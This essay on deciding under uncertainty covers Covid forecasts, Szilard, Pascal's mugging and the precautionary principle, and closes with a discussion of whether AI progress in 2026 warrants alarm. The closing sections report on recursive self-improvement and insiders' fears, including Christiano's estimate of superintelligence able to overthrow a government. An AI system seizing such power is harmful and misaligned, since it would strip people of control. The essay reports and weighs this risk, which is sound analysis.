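In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, Alexander (2020), a psychiatrist who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, argues that the worst mistake of early 2020 was in how people acted. On 20 February, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization would report more than 200,000 coronavirus cases a month later. Two weeks later, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*, they saw no reason to change their minds. On 13 March, Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) gave their figure as 13%. The count was then about 125,000, and growth of 6% a day would have taken it to 200,000 in time. It had passed 200,000 by 19 March, when Good Judgment Open (2020) closed its public version of the question.

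Share prices were also near a record high in mid-February. Alexander concludes that the pandemic was hard to predict, even for the best forecasters, but that people could have prepared for it without predicting it. Journalists who had told readers not to worry later said they were only passing on what experts thought. Alexander would ask them what probability those experts had in mind. Wuhan was already under lockdown, so he doubts that anyone could have defended a figure below 10%, and a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale should have been the headline. Instead, people acted as if the chance were zero until they had proof.

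People can agree roughly on how likely something is and still make different decisions about it. Alexander surveyed a forum about probabilistic reasoning, where many regular users had paid to have their brains frozen after death in the hope of being revived. Those users gave the procedure a 12% chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in it gave it 15%. The people who had paid thought a 12% chance was worth the price.

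Some journalists reasoned this way about the virus. On 6 February 2020 Kelsey Piper wrote that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but possible, and she later urged readers to stock up on essentials. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci also called for preparation that month. In 2014 she had warned about Ebola, citing an official projection of a million cases, and there were about 30,000. Alexander does not count this against her, because she had said only that the worst might happen. That is fair for a single warning, but it also means that a single case cannot show whether someone gives good warnings.

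Alexander's argument is strongest for cheap measures. Extra food in the cupboard and early orders of masks and tests were worth their cost even at a 3% chance. He also applies the argument to quarantine and social distancing at a 10% or 20% chance, but he does not estimate the harm these would do. At a 10% chance, a measure is not worth taking if it does a fifth as much harm as it would prevent. The 10% is also his own guess at what the experts believed. Even the superforecasters had answered a narrower question, about the number of reported cases on a certain day.

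### Waiting for better information

People can often wait and decide later. Suppose the cost and loss are the same as before, 1 and 50, there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a test next month will settle whether it is. Acting now costs 1. If the precaution will still work next month, waiting costs only 0.1 on average, because there is a 90% chance that nobody will need it. Waiting is then better, even though 10% is far above the threshold.

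The precaution may no longer work by then, however. If q is the chance that the news comes too late, the average cost of waiting is

p × (q × L + (1 − q) × C)

The table shows how large q can be before acting at once becomes the better choice.

| Chance that the danger is real | Waiting is better if the chance of being too late is below |
|---|---|
| 4% | 49% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 2% |

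So waiting can be sensible when a danger grows slowly and researchers are about to understand it, but reckless in an epidemic that doubles every week. There is also little point in waiting another year for more evidence when it takes decades of data to distinguish a new trend from noise.

Sometimes people can pay to find out. In 1939 Szilard tried to raise money to test whether splitting uranium releases neutrons, and his wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would work. A less wealthy friend lent him $2,000. Szilard rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons within an afternoon.

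The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and more information is on its way, putting it off has a value of its own. This supports Szilard's case for secrecy, because physicists can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. His group proposed that physicists still send their papers to journals, to record who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them.

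The plan failed because it needed everybody to cooperate. Szilard wrote to the physicist Frédéric Joliot in Paris in February, but in March Joliot's group published its own finding that fission releases neutrons. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, explains that the French physicists could hardly believe everyone would keep to such a pact, which they had heard of only from two refugees. They feared losing credit and funds to rivals, and like Fermi they thought a bomb was many years away. Physicists' self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year later. If a precaution has one chance in five of working, the threshold for taking it is five times as high, so 2% becomes 10%.

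### Early ignorance and late control

In 1935 Szilard had already complained that to many people it would seem "premature to take some action until it will be too late". David Collingridge generalised this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change its course, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, jobs and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. In terms of the table above, waiting lets people learn whether the danger is real but raises the chance of acting too late.

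Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this dilemma. He advised people to choose technologies and policies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply, for example by not relying on a single system. This is good advice where such a choice exists. The dilemma is also less severe for some technologies. Industry gave up most uses of ozone-destroying CFCs within about a decade of the first binding cuts, because chemists had found substitutes.

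People can correct mistakes later only if they can recover from the first one. A society that takes a 1% risk of ruin once will probably be fine. If it takes that risk 100 times, its chance of ruin is 63%, and the gains from the other occasions cannot make up for ruin. Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014) argue that people should keep their strictest precautions for risks of this kind and treat local, limited harms in the ordinary way.

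### Whether people stop listening

A low threshold is of no use if people learn to ignore warnings after false alarms. In Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who respond falls as false alarms become more common. In the simplest version, 10% of people respond if the forecaster warns at a probability of 10%, and 60% respond if the forecaster waits for 60%. The best threshold for a very cheap precaution then rises from almost zero to 58%, close to the 60% at which the UK's Met Office was issuing early warnings of severe weather.

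But Roulston and Smith chose that assumption because it keeps the mathematics simple, and real people may be more patient. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test, since about three in four are false. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed about 4,000 residents of the south-eastern states in 2016. About 30% of them lived in counties where every tornado warning over the previous five years had been false. Yet people in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they had taken protective action. They also overestimated the warnings' accuracy, which may explain why they kept responding.

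Other studies suggest the opposite. Lim and colleagues cite Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015), who found that a county's false alarms did predict whether people acted, and Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), who found that tornadoes killed more people where false alarms had been more common. A typical difference in false-alarm rates between places was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Death counts are better evidence than people's memories of what they did, though places with many false alarms may differ in other ways. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some simulator studies also found that false alarms make drivers less likely to respond to collision warnings, but others found no such difference.

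The cry-wolf effect therefore seems real in some settings but much weaker than in the fable. Few people will hear warnings of a historic transition often enough to get used to them, the way people get used to tornado sirens. One conspicuous false alarm may matter more, as it did for the officials who warned about the 2009 influenza pandemic, which turned out to be mild.

Roulston and Smith would rather have forecasters publish probabilities than raise the threshold for a warning. A forecaster who announces only "warning" or "no warning" has to guess how much a false alarm harms people and how many false alarms they will tolerate. Someone in a mobile home, which a tornado can easily destroy, should take shelter at a lower probability than someone in a solid house. If both know the probability, each can apply their own threshold.

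### Pascal's mugging

The action threshold, C ÷ L, has no lower limit. If the loss is large enough, the threshold can be one in a trillion, and a person who follows the rule must act on a probability that small. The same is true of gains. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen compares a charity that certainly saves one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives in expectation, and many people would choose it. But a charity with one chance in 10²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people also saves ten in expectation, though it will almost certainly save nobody.

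Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007. In a dialogue by Nick Bostrom (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal does not believe him, but however unlikely Pascal thinks the promise is, the mugger can offer a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

Philosophers call the view that accepts such conclusions *fanaticism*. On this view, any certain benefit is worth less than a chance of a sufficiently large one, however small that chance is. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) admits that this is counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse.

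Kosonen describes a person with a year to live who meets the devil. The devil offers a 99.9% chance of ten happy years, and otherwise immediate death, and the person accepts. The devil then offers ten times as many years at 99.9% of the previous probability, and keeps repeating the offer. After ten trades the person has a 99% chance of ten billion years, but after 50,000 the chance of surviving is less than one in 10²¹. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory must accept one of three unwelcome conclusions: that the person should take all the trades, that the person should refuse one of them even though it multiplies the years by ten at almost no extra risk, or that a series of improvements may not add up to an improvement.

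A second argument, simplified here from Kosonen's account, does not use expected values. Someone will draw one of 100 tickets. *Safe* produces one happy life whichever ticket comes up, and *Risky* produces 101 happy lives on ticket 1 and none otherwise. The draw also determines how many happy lives there are on a distant planet that nobody here can affect.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | … | Ticket 100 |
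|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant planet alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 99 |
| Safe plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 100 |
| Risky plus planet | 101 | 1 | 2 | … | 99 |

When the planet is included, the possible totals with Safe are 1 to 100 lives, all equally likely. The totals with Risky are the same except that 101 replaces 100, so Risky looks better. If events on a planet beyond anyone's reach should not affect the choice, Risky must also be better without the planet. The argument also works with a trillion tickets, where Risky is a one in a trillion chance of a trillion and one lives. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to let the choice depend on remote events, which in Wilkinson's version include events in ancient Egypt.

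This is a strong argument, but its premises are less secure than they look. Kosonen points out that they contradict each other if the principle about distant places also covers gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every toss until a coin lands heads. A defender can limit the principle to finite gambles, but then has to explain why it fails for infinite ones. Wilkinson defends the argument about Egypt against two other critics in a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

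Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are good evidence that people neglect a 1% risk, but they hardly show that people are wrong to refuse the mugger.

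### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that people who always maximise expected utility may well end up poor and close to death for nothing. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon had already suggested disregarding anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

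It is hard to decide what to count as one possibility. Suppose a disaster can happen in 20,000 different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Someone who ignores each way separately, as Buffon's limit allows, will ignore a 20% chance of disaster. Repeated risks cause the same problem. If the chance of dying on any one car journey is one in five million, a driver could ignore it every time, but over 50,000 journeys the risk adds up to 1%.

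Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that people who ignore probabilities below some limit will act differently depending on how someone describes the possibilities. They will also not care how small a risk below the limit is, or how bad the outcome would be. If both risks fell below the limit, they could not prefer a one in a million chance of death to a one in 20,000 chance, though anyone would pay something for that reduction in risk.

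Another way out is to cap how good or bad an outcome can count as being. The mugger's offers then stop growing in value, but near the cap a person must refuse trades as attractive as the devil's first ones. The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a middle position, according to a *Summary* of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. He thinks reasonable people need not rank such gambles, so they may choose either option. This avoids the worst conclusions on both sides but gives no guidance in these cases.

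### From ten per cent to one in a trillion

Most practical decisions do not depend on who wins this debate. The table shows how large a loss a precaution would have to prevent to justify spending $2,000 on it, the price of Szilard's radium.

| Probability of the loss | Smallest loss that justifies spending $2,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | $20,000 |
| 1% | $200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 million |
| 1 in a trillion | $2 quadrillion |

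Fermi's 10% is an ordinary probability. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers is only somewhat riskier, and, as UnHerd points out in discussing Alexander's essay, nobody takes an 83% chance of surviving as a reason to play. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes the same point about people who fear human extinction from AI, since they usually give figures such as 10% or 50%. Those figures can be disputed, but they are too large for the argument to count as a Pascal's mugging.

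A probability of 1% is ordinary too. People insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any given year.

People disagree about whether to act on a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who plans their life around such a chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* says people misuse the term "Pascal's Wager" when they apply it to anything more probable than this. But engineers and drug regulators regularly act on risks of 1 in 10,000, because they can count accidents and side effects.

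A one-in-a-trillion chance is comparable to the mugger's case. The loss in the last row is more than fifteen times what the whole world produces in a year. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is far greater than one in a trillion. Yudkowsky adds a practical reason to leave such cases alone: if a great deal is at stake, people can probably find a more likely threat to the same thing, and should work on that first.

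A tiny probability can also be one person's share of a larger one. If a project has a 10% chance of preventing a disaster, a single donor may raise that chance by only one part in a billion. Yudkowsky does not count this as Pascal's mugging, because the whole project's chance of success is large enough to matter. By contrast, the mugger's promise would not become credible however many people paid him.

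### When the precaution is dangerous

Governments have adopted the *precautionary principle* for uncertain dangers. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is compatible with the action threshold, which does not require certainty either. Stronger versions of the principle forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

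The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form is incoherent. Precautions have risks too, so a rule against every unproven risk would forbid the precautions as well as the activity. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until its safety is beyond doubt protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle gives clear advice because they notice one risk and overlook the other.

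Japan shut down its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Electricity became more expensive, so people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell and colleagues (2019) estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from cold by 2014, more than the accident itself caused. Their figure depends on a statistical model of temperature and mortality, and it leaves out any later accident that the shutdown may have prevented.

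The threshold accounts for such effects if C includes the harm a precaution may do. Suppose the precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50 also has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100. Its full cost is then 2, and the threshold rises from 2% to 4%. Defenders of precaution can fairly reply that the companies selling a product will point out the costs of restricting it, while nobody may speak for its future victims. Sunstein himself favours special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also count what the precautions cost.

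Szilard's own precaution had the largest side effect, because the American project that followed it built an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1939, fearing above all that Germany would build such a weapon, he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. By the winter of 1943–44, Byers writes, intelligence sources had reported no evidence of a German bomb project. Nobody could have known that in 1939, so the warning may still have been right. In March 1945 Szilard prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt on the danger that an enemy might one day hide atomic bombs in American cities, but Roosevelt died before they could meet.

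## Whether artificial intelligence is such a moment now

In a February 2026 essay, the American entrepreneur Matt Shumer argued that AI had reached the stage Covid was at in February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone who stockpiled toilet paper seemed eccentric. He argued that AI would prove much bigger than Covid. Fortune printed a version of the essay as *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). According to Pedro Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, people have read the essay more than 70 million times.

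### Shumer's argument

The essay's argument has three main premises:

1. People who work in AI use the newest systems every day, so they see a change before others do.
2. The change has already begun for them. Shumer describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and comes back to a finished program that the AI has also tested.
3. Outsiders are calm because their information is old. Many tried a chatbot in 2023 or early 2024, or use a free version that is over a year behind the paid ones.

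Shumer concludes that people should prepare now, whatever those around them think. He says he is reporting what has already happened in his own job, not making predictions. But he also expects the same to happen in law, finance, medicine and other office work, probably within one to five years, and thinks AI capable of massive disruption could exist by the end of 2026. His forecast for these fields requires a fourth premise, that other work is enough like programming. In Shumer's example, the AI tests an app by opening it, clicking through the buttons and fixing whatever fails. Nobody can test a contract that way, and a lawyer may not learn for years whether a clause holds.

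The first premise is plausible, though Wilbur Wright and Fermi were also insiders, and both underestimated how close a breakthrough was. The second has some support beyond Shumer's own experience, though it comes from a company selling its own model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that its new coding model had helped speed up the research behind it, and that many OpenAI staff described their jobs as fundamentally different from what they had been two months earlier.

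The third premise explains why some people are calm, but not why informed critics disagree. Chilson and Frazier (2026) replied to Shumer in Fortune nine days later with *Something big is happening in AI*. They accept that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but still call Shumer's tone and his other conclusions irresponsible. Shumer's claims also gain no support from seeming overblown to many people. Warnings about the virus seemed overblown in early 2020, but most claims that really are exaggerated seem overblown too.

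### An epidemic needs no customers

Pavón objects that Covid did not depend on human institutions to spread, whereas companies have to buy AI, fit it into their work and decide who is liable for its mistakes. This is a good objection to Shumer's timetable for office jobs. It is weaker against fears about what AI will do inside the laboratories that build it, since a few companies can use AI to develop better AI without waiting for others to adopt it.

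Pavón also complains that Shumer's evidence is almost entirely personal. Early in 2020, researchers could use airline passenger numbers to show that the outbreak was much larger than reported, and others could check the calculation. Shumer offers his own working week and the experience of a few lawyers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures that OpenAI later published on a much larger sample of work. In March, a month after the essay, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed without human help only 13% of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Shumer found his finished apps "usually perfect". Research is harder than building an app, so both reports can be accurate, but his experience was a poor guide to other work.

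Critics also point to Shumer's interests. His company makes an AI writing assistant, as *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* notes, and his essay tells readers to pay for AI subscriptions and follow his account for advice on which model to use. *Response to Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening'* (2026) argues that such urgent advice suits AI companies' revenue models. An author with these interests might well have written the same essay even if the change were small, so the essay's existence is weak evidence that the change is large. His claims may still be true, and anyone can test some of them by trying the newest models.

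Shumer's advice might be worth following even if it has only a modest chance of helping. He recommends a $20-a-month subscription and an hour of practice a day for six months. If an hour is worth $20, the total cost is about $3,700. That is worth paying for a 10% chance of preventing a $37,000 loss, which is less than a year's pay for many office workers. But Shumer also writes that AI will improve at whatever displaced workers retrain for. If so, it is unclear how long skill with AI tools would protect anyone.

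### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed reassuring view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Slides for Narayanan's talk of the same name divide a technology's progress into stages:

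1. *Invention*: researchers develop a method or capability, such as large language models.
2. *Innovation*: companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor.
3. *Early adoption*: some people start to use the products, for example to make simple apps.
4. *Adaptation*: people and organisations change how they live and work to take advantage of it.

Each stage takes time, and fast progress at the first does not necessarily speed up the last. For example, the economist Paul David (1990) found that American factories made large productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. On this view, an AI system's test scores measure invention and are little help in predicting when most people's lives will change.

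The theory's emphasis has changed as AI has improved. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) already stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) stood by the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) most recently restated the theory in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than its capabilities do. They also want serious institutional reforms and more work on making society resilient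 to the harm AI may do.

This reassurance is mainly about pace, so it is closest to the geologist's claim that an eruption is far off. It does not tell people to carry on as before. It also depends on whether recursive self-improvement will come soon, and people need a probability of that to judge how calm to be. The summaries of the view in the July and November restatements do not give one.

One reply is that AI may remove the bottlenecks. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AI systems. If it does, a company would no longer have to wait for its staff to learn new habits. That seems right for some bottlenecks, but a hospital would still need permission to let a machine prescribe drugs, and voters could refuse it. New firms built around AI might grow faster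 than old ones can adapt, though they would face the same laws.

### What the adoption figures show

Stanford University's AI Index found that 88% of organisations had adopted AI in 2025, according to International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026). But US Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that only a quarter of American businesses use it. The surveys cover different populations, and an organisation can count as an adopter if one department has tried a chatbot.

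How much people use AI is more informative. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians, concludes that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

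These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account and count against Shumer's expectation that other professions would soon follow the programmers. They are much weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, because a survey of offices in Ohio would probably look much the same whether a laboratory were one year or twenty years away from automating its own research. The likelihood ratio of slow adoption is therefore close to 1 on that question, but well below 1 on whether most office work is changing now.

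### How the forecasters did

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people who were either superforecasters or experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. They answered 172 questions about dangers and technologies, and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to come due.

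Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about standard tests of language models: MATH, a set of competition maths problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The last column shows the probability the experts gave to the actual result, divided by the probability the other group gave it.

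| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who misjudged that would have been wrong four times for the same reason. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent. The combined ratio is probably somewhat higher than the ratio for a single result and far lower than 65 to 1.

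The same caution made the superforecasters more accurate than the experts on climate technology, where progress was slow. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The superforecasters also expected less change than the experts did in AI, but progress there was fast, so their forecasts were less accurate than the experts'.

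Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The "no change" rule did well because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who never predicts a recession is right in most years for the same reason, but neither approach helps to recognise a turning point.

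The results also do not show whom to believe about the largest risks, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A better test will come in 2030, on the question of whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

Newer surveys show that expert opinion has been unstable. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer new questions about once a month. Because these forecasts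 are regular and dated, people will be able to check how accurate the experts' reassurances are.

### What the laboratories measured

Recursive self-improvement should show up first inside AI companies, and in autumn 2026 outsiders got unusually detailed information about three of them. Google DeepMind published its findings in October, and Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) describes them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared on 18 November. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic. Patel (2026) summarises METR's conclusions and Anthropic's own figures in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

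| Laboratory | Finding | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided | 23% in March |
| OpenAI | They completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided | 13% in March |
| Anthropic | In August, AI led more than 26% of research and development work | Under 1% in February |
| Anthropic | Progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before | |
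| Google DeepMind | No significant speed-up in AI progress; people steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes | |

The hours in OpenAI's figures are estimates of how long a person would need. Success varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The odds of success in the first row rose from 0.30 to 0.85, nearly threefold, in seven months. If they rose by the same factor again, agents would complete about 71% of these tasks by May 2027. Two measurements are too few to tell whether that will happen, for the same reason that the ceiling of an S-curve cannot be predicted from its early part.

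People still make the main decisions. Fortune (2026) quotes an earlier OpenAI post, from September, in which the company said that people set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. At that time, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's researchers nevertheless find agents useful enough to run up large bills, which reach up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest use, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

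A simple formula shows how much such help can speed up research as a whole. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *f* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ f)

If half of a laboratory's work consists of well-defined tasks and AI doubles their speed, the laboratory's work as a whole gets only a third faster. Even if AI did that half instantly, research would go only twice as fast. To fit ten years of progress into six months, AI would have to speed up at least 95% of the work. This calculation is a little pessimistic, since researchers can shift their effort towards whatever AI does well. But it explains why AI can write most of a company's code without a large effect on the company's progress.

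The formula may also help to reconcile Google DeepMind's finding with a later remark by Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He seems to have meant only that AI helps to build its successors. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, that help could be large and still only keep progress steady. In October, the laboratory had attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

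Faster progress in AI would not prove that AI is improving itself. Epoch AI, a research group, found that from April 2024 the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose 90% faster than before. It also found an acceleration in three of four measures it examined, and attributes this to reasoning models, which people designed to work through a problem step by step before answering.

### The gap between tests and work

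The best-known evidence of rapid progress is METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the length of tasks AI could complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months for six years. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, extrapolated such trends to describe superintelligence arriving within a few years.

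The writer Ramez Naam, who foresaw the fall in the price of solar power, thinks AI companies' own data refute these charts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) considers the longest tasks that agents complete with 80% reliability. Extending METR's trend with Epoch AI's index gives almost 27 hours for the best models in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the real figure inside OpenAI and 177 times the real figure inside Google, which would make the real figures about 12 and 9 minutes. He attributes the gap partly to the tests, which favour neat tasks that a computer can grade over the messy tasks of real work.

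The size of the gap depends a lot on the 80% standard. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so at a 50% standard their limit is around two hours, about ten times the limit at 80%. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks may be impossible. If a quarter of the tasks people give agents were impossible as stated, no agent could reach 80%. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam has good evidence that the trend on tests overstates what AI can reliably do at work, but weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving at work.

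### Famous problems and Patel's change of mind

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than most people expected. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In October 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, in 88 hours. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question about the limits of efficient calculation since the late 1970s. Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026) calls this the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

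Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics up to October helped change his mind. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He quotes Toby Ord's caution that there is "very little evidence" that AI systems "can ask powerful questions" in mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs such questions less, because mathematicians want to understand, while AI companies mainly want methods that work, and a tireless search through combinations of known ideas can find those.

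The comparison is incomplete because a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing whether a training method works on a large model may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Hardly anyone had called these mathematical problems mechanical before AI solved them. That is a reason for some suspicion when people decide after each success that mathematics was more mechanical than it had seemed, as they did with chess.

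In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalls having argued for a year and a half that AI models lack basic abilities to learn, and that this limits their productivity. He does not claim that today's models can replace office workers, so his view of present-day offices is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. He disagrees with them about whether AI research can be automated first, and how much would follow if it were.

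Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo debated that question on Patel's podcast in late November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) puts Erdil's median estimate for full automation at 2040. The two disagree mainly about a "software-only" explosion. Kokotajlo thinks that better AI could keep finding more efficient ways to use the same chips and data, so that progress feeds on itself. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long feedback loop is too weak to make it likely.

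### When the insiders are the ones who worry

In most of the earlier cases, recognised experts were calmer than events justified, and the warnings came from a few people at the edge of the profession or outside it. In AI, many of the alarmed people are at the centre of the field. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026, Axios) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Of the more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates who spoke to Mills, some think the problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

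Other insiders have spoken under their own names. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, and that he wants a pause in research on more powerful systems. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Parekh (2026), in *Compaction is the New 640K*, describes as a call for the industry to pace itself.

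This alarm deserves less weight if the same people would raise it even when the danger was small. AI companies can gain from alarm because it advertises how powerful their products are, and because any strict rules that follow may hurt smaller rivals more. Shumer had more obvious reasons to write as he did. But a company earns nothing from a model it cannot release, so employees who call their company's models unsafe speak against their employer's immediate interest, and probably their own. The anonymous sources also gain no fame.

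Selection bias is a more serious problem. Two dozen people are a small part of two large companies, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take jobs in AI laboratories. The employees share colleagues and internal test results, so the twentieth alarmed employee adds much less evidence than the first. But they do have information that the public lacks, because nobody outside can try an unreleased model, even by following Shumer's advice to subscribe to the best available version.

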